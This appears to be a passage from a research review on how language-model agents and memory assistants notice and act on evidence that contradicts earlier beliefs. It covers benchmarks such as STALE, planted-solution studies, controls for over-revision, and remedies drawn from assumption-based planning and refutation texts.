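A language model, Claude, read each trace to the end before coding it. It therefore knew what had gone wrong when it judged whether an earlier observation was a warning, which is the condition that produces hindsight bias. Wang and colleagues had no human coders to compare it with, and say the obvious next step is for people to check some of the records. The traces come from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

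### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents neglected evidence in 68% of the traces they sampled from 25,000 runs. They balanced the sample across scientific domains, models and levels of difficulty, and used only traces in which the agent wrote out its reasoning. They did not select for failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted each trace into a graph. It first labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then drew arrows between related steps to show, for example, that a test examined a hypothesis or that a result contradicted one. Each label and arrow needed a supporting quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the trace.

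The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. An anaesthetist's reasoning about the catheter might produce this one:

hypothesis (the lungs are causing the resistance) → test (pass a catheter) → evidence (it sticks) → update (the tube may be blocked)

This is revision driven by refutation, which appeared in 26% of traces. If no later step had used the fact that the catheter stuck, the graph would show neglected evidence instead. In 71% of traces, the agent never updated a belief, and in 53% it left at least one hypothesis without designing a test for it. In one run, a simulation kept failing because the agent had mistaken a folder for a file. The agent blamed the heating rate, and after three error messages it had revised none of its six hypotheses.

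The 68% is hard to interpret because it counts traces rather than results. If one unused result is enough for a trace to count, an agent that used 95% of its results and neglected the rest at random would show neglect in 68% of traces containing 22 results (1 − 0.95<sup>22</sup>). That might be sensible, since good scientists don't use every result either. Other neglect is plainly a mistake. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, then guessed without consulting the list.

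Nobody has established how much evidence an agent should use in these tasks. In the hidden-fault experiment with gene networks, researchers could calculate which results separated the true fault from its rivals, but most real tasks don't allow this. It is also unclear how high the 26% should be, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to refute. The share of contradicted hypotheses that agents later revised would be a more useful figure. Researchers could calculate it from the graphs, which already mark contradictions and updates.

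The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, human coders agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7%. However, an expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading, which may have raised the agreement. Agreement that a step is evidence also doesn't show whether the agent should have acted on it.

### Solutions left where agents would find them

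Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, made sure the unused information was relevant by planting complete solutions to the agents' tasks. In terminal tasks and software repairs, they put the solution in a file in the agent's working folder. In tasks with everyday apps, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it then opened, ran or requested it.

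When an agent saw the solution but did not use it, another language model read the agent's next three turns and classified its behaviour. The table combines the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, as percentages of the attempts in which the agent saw the solution.

| Tasks | Tried to use it | Only mentioned it | Never mentioned it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 46% | 24% | 27% | 3% |
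| Software repairs | 18% | 1% | 80% | 2% |
| Everyday apps | 1% | 21% | 78% | 1% |

"Other" covers agents that said they preferred their own approach, or planned to look at the solution and never did. In their discussion, Engländer and colleagues write that agents which left the solution alone never mentioned it. Their own figures contradict this. In the terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in half of the attempts where it left it alone. But a mention can mean very little. One agent listed "solution" among the names of the available apps, then went straight on to the phone app.

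A planted solution is an imperfect example of contradicting evidence. It counts against the assumption that the agent has to work out the answer itself, but an agent might have good reason to leave it alone, as a student might with an answer sheet found during an exam. The coder found no attempt in which an agent said it suspected a trap. In the terminal tasks, the instructions told agents to investigate every file they discovered, so leaving the solution file unopened was a mistake. Deliberate avoidance is harder to rule out in the other tasks, because an agent trained not to use leaked answers might ignore one without comment.

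Evidence can affect an agent that never mentions it in its written reasoning, but the agents' success rates here provide an independent check. Planting the solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on terminal tasks, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on software repairs and from 40.5% to 43.1% on everyday apps. The solutions seem to have made little difference on the last two.

An auditor who can still run the agent can make a similar comparison for a single observation by restarting the run from the same point, several times with the observation and several times without it. If the agent keeps the false premise equally often either way, the observation probably had little effect on that premise, even if the trace mentions it.

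## Testing a system by planting contradicting evidence

Unlike an auditor, who has to work with whatever evidence happened to turn up, a tester can plant an observation that contradicts a known premise and run the same task with and without it as often as necessary.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants notice that their memories are out of date. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but if the user then asks for a commuting plan, the assistant should not suggest the bike.

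Anyone building such a test must choose which premise to target, whether the planted evidence contradicts it explicitly, how many inferences it takes to get from the evidence to the contradiction, how much unrelated material to put between the premise and the evidence, and how to find out what the system believes afterwards.

### Which premise to target

The system should have learned the premise from the test itself. Otherwise, it can answer correctly from background knowledge, which hides a failure to use the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about cell biology along with the data needed to answer them. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. On ten tasks about genes, Zhang and Li reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer. Agents followed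 the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names, and in 93% when they couldn't.

A test can use facts that no model can have learned in training, such as how an imaginary user gets to work. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses logic problems about things with nonsense names, such as "Kitylu".

A tester also needs to know how well supported the premise is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates a belief's content (what the system predicts) from its weight (how many new observations the prediction counts for). Suppose one agent has seen a coin land heads 7 times in 10 and another has seen 700 heads in 1,000. Both put the chance of heads at 70%. If each then sees ten tails in a row, the first agent's estimate should fall to 35% and the second's only to 69%. A tester who didn't know their histories might call the second agent stubborn.

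One solution is to give every system the same evidence for the premise, in the same form. *Same Answer, Different Future* found that the form of the evidence affected the weight of a language model's belief more than the amount did. Another solution is to plant a signal strong enough to overturn even a well-supported premise. For example, a broken leg stops someone from cycling to work, however many times they have done it before.

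### Open and implied contradictions

Contradicting evidence is easiest to notice when it is an explicit announcement. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent starts with an old version of some information, such as an expense limit, and then receives a tool result with a notice that the information has changed. The same tasks also have a version in which the agent gets the final information from the start. An agent that fails both versions probably can't do the task, whereas one that fails only after a correction has trouble revising. But in most of the tasks, the correction arrives before the agent has used the old information, so they don't test whether it can undo its own work.

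Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much an error message helps agents notice that a tool call has gone wrong. Six models worked through tasks such as booking travel, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but false value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but the false value in only 58.8%. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. The false value therefore raised the rate of reported problems by 32 percentage points, which is a better measure of its effect than 58.8%.

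STALE uses only implied contradictions, which Chao and colleagues call implicit conflicts. In an implicit conflict, a later observation combined with ordinary knowledge makes an earlier belief untenable, but nobody in the conversation says that the belief is wrong or out of date. "I no longer cycle" would not qualify, because the user states the change directly.

### How many inferences lie between

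In the easier of STALE's two types of conflict, both observations concern the same fact. For example, a user who gave Seattle as home later mentions getting the power and water connected at a new flat in Portland. In the harder type, the new observation changes one fact, and that change undermines another. The cyclist is an example of this type, because the injury concerns the user's health and affects the commute only indirectly.

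Requiring more inferences makes a test harder, but it can also make the correct answer less certain. In another of the harder scenarios, a user who had become used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user has left Portland, but a holiday in the desert would also explain the scorpion. Although human reviewers removed scenarios that relied on a loose association, this one remained, which suggests that some answers scored as failures may be reasonable. A tester can check by asking people who haven't seen the intended answer how strongly the new observation counts against the old belief.

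In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues tested six memory systems on similar problems. When a changed fact should have changed another fact that depended on it, the systems were right 2.9% of the time on average. When the change should have left an earlier answer uncertain, they were right 1.4% of the time. They were adequate at retrieving facts that had not changed.

To measure how one extra inference affects accuracy, a tester has to keep everything else the same. Sadhu and colleagues can do this because their program generates new problems with chains of any length, but their main comparison of easy and hard problems changes several things at once. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one type of problem fell from 64% on the easy problems to 55% on the hard ones, which had more objects and more distracting facts as well as longer chains.

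### How much unrelated material to add

Each STALE scenario hides the two important conversations among 48 others, totaling about 150,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). Chao and colleagues took the 48 others from an existing test and removed any that might bear on the belief in question.

This makes the test realistic, but a system may fail because it has lost track of one of the conversations, not because it can't connect them. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Jung and colleagues found that reducing the filler didn't fix their systems' difficulty with dependent facts. But *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models revised less reliably when more turns separated a piece of evidence from its correction.

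Running every scenario with and without the 48 filler conversations would separate failures to revise a belief from failures to find the right memories. If a system still suggests the bike when given only the two relevant conversations, it has not used the injury to revise its belief about the commute. If it fails only when the filler is included, it more likely had trouble finding the right memories.

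### Asking, presupposing and watching

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type, with three queries per scenario. In the cyclist's case, the first query asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the user still rides every day and asks for a bike maintenance plan. The third asks for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the injury.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses from four models given the whole history as text. The Claude result comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, which Chao and colleagues updated after the paper.

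| Model | Easier type: asked directly | Easier: old fact presupposed | Easier: behaviour | Harder type: asked directly | Harder: old fact presupposed | Harder: behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |

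Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. When someone asked whether a fact was out of date, it could tell in 92% of cases, but it objected in only 30% when someone assumed the fact was still true.

This doesn't show that Gemini believed the old fact. Models may go along with a false assumption without believing it, as Norby's listener does in the gold tooth example. A bike also needs maintenance even if its owner has a broken leg. The query with the false assumption therefore tests both what a system believes and whether it will point out the error. That is worth testing because an assistant that recommends a new cycling route to someone with a broken leg is unhelpful whatever it believes.

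The direct question has the opposite weakness. It names cycling, which reminds the model of the old premise and so supplies half of the connection the model is supposed to make. A high score shows that the model can make the connection when prompted, but not that it would do so unprompted.

Watching behaviour avoids both problems, but an assistant can behave correctly by luck. It might suggest the bus to an injured user only because most people can take one. On the harder type, Claude Opus 4.6 responded suitably to 36.5% of the everyday requests but recognised only 21% of the changes when asked. Chao and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of the memory systems they tested and concluded that recognising a change and adapting to it are partly separate abilities, but lucky suggestions could also produce this pattern. Making the same request after a history with no injury would show how often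 the assistant leaves out the bike anyway.

A language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 95.8% of 240 responses. Where they differed, the model was usually too strict. It rejected 7 of the 42 behavioural responses that people accepted, so the real behavioural scores may be slightly higher.

### Old memories beside new ones

Many assistants store short notes and retrieve the ones that seem relevant instead of rereading every past conversation. Chao and colleagues examined one such system, LightMem, which searches its old notes whenever new information arrives. The three notes it retrieved included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for update and left the rest in place alongside the new information.

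This later led LightMem to give wrong answers even when it had retrieved the new evidence. When asked directly about the old fact, it included the new evidence among the 20 notes it retrieved in 77.5% of cases, but still answered 56.1% of those cases wrongly. When the query presupposed the old fact, it failed in 99% of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence. One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly said that the user had moved when asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it provided them, because the old note ranked first in its search and the best note about Austin ranked tenth.

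LightMem was running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a better model might have marked more of the notes. The 3.3% also doesn't reveal whether the model missed the conflict or saw it and kept the note. (A system that Chao and colleagues designed to check old notes as new information arrives scored 68% overall with the same small model.)

Models that read the whole history may also not connect the old and new conversations until they are asked a question. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models. Attention is how much a model draws on each part of a text while processing another part. While processing the new conversation, the models drew on the old one little more than on an unrelated conversation next to it. They drew on both much more when they reached the question. This would help explain why the wording of the question matters so much, although attention is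 only a rough guide to what affects an answer.

### Scores from newer models

*The Memory Trust Gap*, a paper from September 2026, still gives 55.2% as the best score for a model on STALE. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some other models on the harder type that month, but they changed the task so that an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared information, and the agent returns. Using the best of the existing methods they compared, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 30% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 27%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the harder type in the original test, but the scores can't safely be compared because the tasks differ.

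Related tests suggest that later 2026 models still had this difficulty. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on conflicting memories that had no clear resolution. The models were better at recognising a conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user about it. In Jung and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 partly overcame the problem with dependent facts when it kept its memory in files, but at about 70 times the usual cost. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

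### Right answers without any sign of revision

A system may also see false evidence and still reach the right answer without ever mentioning that the evidence was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often this happens. The researchers began with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question by looking up several facts. They made one result that the answer depended on false, missing or irrelevant, then let the agent continue with working tools.

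They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement. The agent still gave the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, it answered correctly without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, and in only about a third did it both answer correctly and acknowledge the error. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results, but usually not false ones that read well. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71% to 78%, depending on the condition.

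Silent recovery counts as revision only if the agent had believed the false result. It may have believed it and changed its mind after a later search, or it may have known the answer from training and never accepted the false result. An agent can also keep a false belief and still answer correctly. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a director was born in Lyon instead of Paris will still get the country right. This should be less common here, because the researchers chose results that the answer relied on.

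To distinguish these cases, a tester can copy the run just after the false result and ask the copy what it believes, then do the same at the end of the run. An agent that believed the false result at first and rejects it at the end has revised its belief, whether or not it said so. The tester should also ask about something else that would follow from the false result, in case the agent corrected its answer but kept the belief.

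Silent recovery is a success for someone who only wants the answer. It is less satisfactory if another agent or a person will later use the same record, which contains a false result that isn't marked as false.

A single correct answer also can't show that an agent followed the evidence. Zhang and Li deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell from the data, then asked an agent which gene identifies that type. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, because it was "the only option left". It still got full marks on the benchmark. Zhang and Li therefore ran each question with the evidence intact, withdrawn and reversed. They credited a correct answer only if the agent also changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was withdrawn, and switched its answer when the evidence was reversed. By this standard, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%.

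Repeated runs also need a baseline, because runs can end differently even without a planted fault. After receiving a false value, Kraishan's agents left the simulated environment in the same state as an independent run without faults 60.4% of the time. Two runs without faults matched 63.3% of the time, so the mismatch rate was only 2.9 percentage points higher with false values. This comparison may still miss some harm, because a false value that an agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing the environment.

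### Controls for over-revision

Every scenario in STALE contains a real conflict, so a system that answered every direct question with "that may have changed" would get full marks on those questions. The marking instructions only require it to recognise that the old fact may be out of date. Detecting such a system requires scenarios in which it should keep the belief. In the cyclist's case, the user could mention that a colleague had broken a leg.

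*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) includes a control in which one reason for a conclusion is withdrawn but another still supports it. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The tester then withdraws B's priority, but B is still the correct choice because it has the highest score. In a matching set of problems, another candidate has the highest score, so the model should switch to that candidate.

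Ten models got every initial choice right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when they should have switched, but only 46.7% of the time when they should have kept their answer. A test with only problems that required switching would have made them look very good at revision. They often seem to have treated losing a reason for B as a reason against B. When Park and colleagues let the models write a short explanation first, accuracy on the problems where they should have kept their answer rose to 74.5%.

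The bias was not universal. On a set of problems about tracking changing situations, the models were slightly better at keeping answers than at changing them (64.5% versus 56.4%). All ten models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

Xu and colleagues tested for three kinds of error. In one of their tasks, the model sees groups of three numbers, each group marked "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule, and must list every rule that is still possible. For example, marking 3, 8, 1 "yes" eliminates "the numbers are in ascending order" but not "the sum is greater than 10". If the mark is later corrected to "no", the first rule becomes possible again and the second is eliminated.

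On this task, Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates were 60% for updating after a correction, 47% for keeping its list when new examples added nothing, and 84% for keeping a correct list despite irrelevant remarks. The remarks encouraged the model's current answer, invoked an authority, or applied emotional or time pressure, and those invoking an authority had the worst effect. An expert's word can be good evidence in ordinary life, so these remarks work as a control only if the task makes clear what counts as evidence.

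These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each problem several times and counted it as failed if any run failed. A model that fails 20% of the time would fail at least one of five runs 67% of the time. Counting any failure is a sensible standard for reliability, but a tester who wants to know how often a single run fails should report that rate too.

A test should also score the two kinds of error separately. *PACMI* (2026) reports how often a memory system discards something it should have kept and how often it keeps something it should have discarded. Averaging the two scores can hide the difference between them. For example, in one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, a method that erased the agent's memory rejected all the outdated information but preserved none of the valid information.

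### Scoring a test

Suppose a tester runs 200 trials with a planted contradiction and records how far the agent gets in each. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| Step | Trials that reached it | Share of trials that reached the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Registered the signal | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Linked it to the premise | 90 | 56% |
| Revised the premise | 60 | 67% |
| Acted on the change | 45 | 75% |

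The agent succeeded in 45 of 200 trials (22.5%), but that figure alone doesn't show what to fix. The largest proportional loss is at linking, where 44% of the remaining trials drop out. If the linking rate rose to 80% and the later rates stayed the same, the agent would act correctly in 64 trials, compared with 54 if the revising rate rose to 80% instead. But the later rates might fall, since contradictions that are hard to link may also be harder to act on.

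Linking may not be the weakest step, because with this many trials the difference between 56% and 67% could be chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. The tester could be much more certain after several hundred more trials.

Asking whether the signal affects the premise would point out the connection between them, so the tester should ask an open question, such as "Does anything you have seen change your assumptions?" The question should go to a copy of the run, because asking the agent itself could prompt it to revise. Sadhu and colleagues ask models whether a new fact weakens a conclusion and whether the conclusion still holds. Several models correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion but still kept it. This is good evidence of a failure to revise, but it can't show how often the models would have noticed the connection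 without being asked.

Some agents will act correctly without having passed the earlier steps, perhaps by luck or out of caution. The tester should count these trials separately instead of adding them to the 45.

Suppose the tester also runs 200 control trials containing oddities irrelevant to the premise, and the agent wrongly gives up the premise in 20. Its revision rate is then 30% in the contradiction trials and 10% in the controls. A second agent with rates of 60% and 50% would score twice as high on contradictions but would hardly distinguish them from irrelevant oddities.

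Even a 10% rate of wrong revisions may be too high if most oddities are harmless. Suppose an agent with the first agent's rates meets 1,000 oddities, of which only 50 undermine a premise. It will revise correctly in 15 of those 50 cases and wrongly in 95 of the other 950, so about six in seven of its revisions will be mistakes. That might be acceptable if revising means a quick check, but not if it means abandoning a correct diagnosis.

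## Measures that help evidence reach the right premise

Once a tester knows at which step an agent loses contradicting evidence, they can choose a remedy for that step. For example, someone who might fail under pressure to connect evidence to the assumption it undermines can make the connection beforehand, by writing down what the plan assumes and what they would expect to see if an assumption were failing.

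### Naming premises and warning signs in advance

While helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, RAND, an American research institute, developed a procedure for linking evidence to the assumptions behind a plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan, then work out which of them could plausibly fail and how. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how safe the assumption is. The last two steps are to choose actions that make the assumption more likely to hold and actions that prepare for its failure.

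Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. The plan may also assume that the guest likes seafood, which the host might never think to check. Dewar suggests showing other people the list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the important ones the planners could think of. A newcomer may then add one that seems obvious.

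Planners also have to imagine how an assumption could fail. RAND asked 16 officers and analysts to suppose they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and had to guess the Army's role. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, which showed what changes they thought possible.

Dewar and colleagues also retell a case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, but they might fall if European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their market. Shell's planners worked out what a reforming Soviet government would look like and who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, the planners could recognize this as evidence about the price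 of gas.

Most signposts are less clear. The Army assumed, for example, that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. A single United Nations intervention would be only weak evidence against this, and Dewar and colleagues thought that even three in the next four conflicts would be ambiguous. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (2018) proposes judging signposts partly by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable and convincing. Raso demonstrates criteria for signposts on a computer model of flood protection on the Niger River, but the case is hypothetical.

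The evidence that the procedure prevents surprises is mostly anecdotal. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed continued economic growth. Its head of planning agreed in late 2000 to consider a downturn, which began before the company had finished doing so. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* provides some indirect support from a small sample of intelligence reports. The minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others. But more careful analysts may be more likely to use such techniques, and a broader range isn't necessarily more accurate.

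UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, applies a similar idea to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires indicators that each tie a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that a car recognises pedestrians too late at most once per 100,000 kilometres, and the threshold is three late recognitions in that distance. If the count reaches three, the engineers don't have to work out which claim to doubt, because the indicator is already tied to it.

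Some of the alarms will be false. If the true rate is exactly one per 100,000 kilometres, chance alone will produce three or more about 8% of the time. A company with 50 such indicators would get about four false alarms in each period, and its engineers might start to ignore them.

A threshold also helps only if someone compares the evidence with it. The crew of Flight 1420 had a 20-knot crosswind limit to judge the landing by, but they had to work out the crosswind themselves while flying the approach. An instrument that calculated the crosswind and compared it with the limit would have shown them whether the wind was too strong to land, although the captain could still have continued the approach.

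### Bringing the belief and the contradiction to mind together

Signposts help only with premises that someone has listed. To change a belief, psychologists often try to make people think of it and the evidence against it at the same time.

The psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien set out the reasoning behind this in their 2014 Knowledge Revision Components framework. It assumes that new information doesn't erase an old belief from memory. If the two come to mind together, a reader can notice the conflict and connect them. The new information then competes with the old belief for recall whenever the subject comes up, and it becomes more likely to be recalled instead as the reader connects it to other knowledge. Explaining why the new information is true supplies some of those connections.

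A refutation text puts this into practice by stating the false belief, saying it is wrong, and explaining what is true. For the pupils who thought a bulb uses up current, it might read: "Many people think a bulb uses up some of the current. It doesn't. The same current flows out of the bulb as flows in, but the bulb takes energy from it." An ordinary textbook might give only the correct account, which a pupil could learn without comparing it with the old belief.

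In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, Schroeder and Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that refutation texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group. That is a useful gain for a few extra sentences, but the writer has to know the false belief in advance. Teachers know the common mistakes about electricity, but nobody could have written a refutation text for the Mumbai team before they passed the tube.

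In an emergency, a second person can do a similar job if they don't already share the first diagnosis. David Woods (1984) analysed how nuclear control room crews handled 99 simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their own mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistakes in diagnosing the state of the plant, which only outsiders with "fresh eyes" caught.

A newcomer who hears "we have a bronchospasm" may start from the same premise as everyone else. It is probably better to tell them only that the bag is tight and ask what could cause it. They also have to speak up. The first officer of Flight 1455 saw that the approach was outside the limits but did not say so.

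### Predicting before looking

People and agents can also set up the comparison themselves by writing down what they expect before they look. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with language-model agents doing household and science tasks in text-based simulated worlds. Their agents sometimes kept looking for a knife after seeing one on a table.

To find out what an agent believed at each moment, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to its history and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer:

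A = y × [(ℓ<sub>yes</sub> − ℓ<sub>no</sub>) with the history − (ℓ<sub>yes</sub> − ℓ<sub>no</sub>) without it]

Here ℓ is the raw score that the model gives a word before choosing its answer, and y is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Subtracting the scores obtained without the history removes any bias that comes from the question itself. When A is positive, the agent leans towards the correct answer.

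In 100 cases where agents had neglected an observation, A was near zero before the agent acted and strongly negative after it acted but before it saw the result. Once the agent saw the result, A rose slightly but stayed negative. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia, although the belief that persists is only an expectation the agent formed one step earlier. They selected cases where agents had neglected the evidence, so the measurements don't show how common such neglect is.

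Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down an estimate of what its last action should have produced, a comparison with what it observed, and a revised short summary of its beliefs before each new action. The table shows the average gain in success rate over three sets of tasks, including some tasks of a kind not seen in training.

| How the agent worked before the change | Average gain in percentage points |
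|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, acting without written reasoning | Between 5 and 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning in writing before each action | Just under 2 |
| Small Qwen models, with training in the new method | 10.4 |

Much of the benefit for DeepSeek may therefore come from writing down any reasoning at all. But the content of the reasoning also mattered. On one set of tasks, an agent using Estimate-Verify-Update succeeded 49.8% of the time, while one that reflected on its answers several times wrote more and succeeded 46.3% of the time. The larger gain with training is hard to interpret because the trained models were much smaller and had more room to improve.

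The researchers' formula for the estimate also includes the new observation in the model's input, so the agent didn't strictly predict before looking, and the model could adjust its "expectation" to fit. Hiding the observation until the estimate was complete would test the idea better and might work better.

With one of the Qwen models, the method reduced the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, because the agent kept a summary of its beliefs instead of its whole history. But the summary may preserve a conclusion and lose the observation behind it, as with Sophia's red sock.

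### Making the agent record its hypotheses

An agent can notice a surprise and still leave its confidence unchanged. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which keeps a permanent log of each hypothesis, its probability and the evidence for and against it. The agent chooses the probabilities, but it can change one only by attaching a piece of evidence. Test results also need a check that the method and the result are sound. The software lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

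The agent's task was to explain which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors. In one run, it gave a textbook explanation involving electron states a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing, a change an auditor can read directly from the log.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that made and revised plans. Both agents used GPT-5.5, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its relevant steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas the agent with the protocol usually followed new evidence with an update. The setup partly explains this difference, since the protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs and the software counts each use of it. The planning agent may have updated its beliefs without recording the change. The comparison also doesn't show which agent's explanations were more accurate.

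Across three research questions in the log, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may have tested the ones it favoured too leniently. It also judged whether its own evidence was sound, so an independent check would be valuable.

Weaker models used the protocol less well. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them. GPT-4.1 proposed four, and in one run it did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. The software could stop the model from changing a belief without evidence, but couldn't make it use the evidence it had.

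### Deciding what new information invalidates

The protocol records which hypotheses grew out of which, but refuting one doesn't automatically lower the probability of those that grew out of it. CUPMEM, the memory system that Chao and colleagues built alongside their STALE test, looks for such knock-on effects whenever new information arrives. It works as follows:

1. It extracts facts about the user's current situation and files each under one of ten headings, such as health or transport. A broken leg goes under health.
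2. It compares the new fact with older ones of the same kind, and adds, refines or replaces as necessary.
3. It predicts which other headings the change might affect, and collects old memories from them. A broken leg might affect transport, so this step finds the memory about cycling to work. It also picks up a limited number of memories from elsewhere in case the prediction missed something.
4. A language model decides whether each old memory still holds. The system keeps outdated memories but labels them as such. If the old fact is no longer safe to rely on and the new one is unclear, it marks the current situation as unknown.
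5. When the user asks something, the system checks what the question takes for granted, rejects any outdated premise, and answers from the memories that still hold.

This resembles a truth maintenance system, except that a language model has to guess the connections because nobody recorded them. The table compares the results with those of two models working alone. Each cell gives the percentage of correct responses for the easier conflicts, then for the harder ones.

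| Query | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 30 / 9.5 | 91 / 89 | 92 / 69 |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 0 / 0 | 78 / 75 | 30 / 14 |
| Makes an everyday request | 11 / 1.5 | 32 / 43 | 71 / 55 |

With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did far better than Gemini at rejecting outdated premises, but considerably worse on everyday requests that gave no hint of the change. To plan a commute, for example, the system has to work out for itself that the user's transport and health both matter, and then give sensible advice. A better model might help with both steps.

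CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test. Spending more doesn't guarantee better results, since another system cost $0.38 and scored 5.1%. The same researchers designed CUPMEM and the test, although they say they fixed the headings beforehand without using the test scenarios. More seriously, STALE has no controls for over-revision, so CUPMEM may also be labelling valid memories as outdated.

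### Passing changes through a map of causes

Computer networks often come with a partial map of which parts depend on which. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses such a map to diagnose failures in online services. An ordinary program chooses the next component to examine and collects its logs and measurements. A language model then labels that component as healthy, a cause or a symptom. If the label changes, the program passes the change to the neighbouring components, and the model examines them again.

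In one example, a database runs out of memory, and this initially appears to be the cause of the failure. When the model then receives evidence of unusually heavy traffic to the database, it relabels the memory shortage as a symptom. The relabeling continues back through each component until it reaches the website's front page, where a flash sale had started the surge. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled up again.

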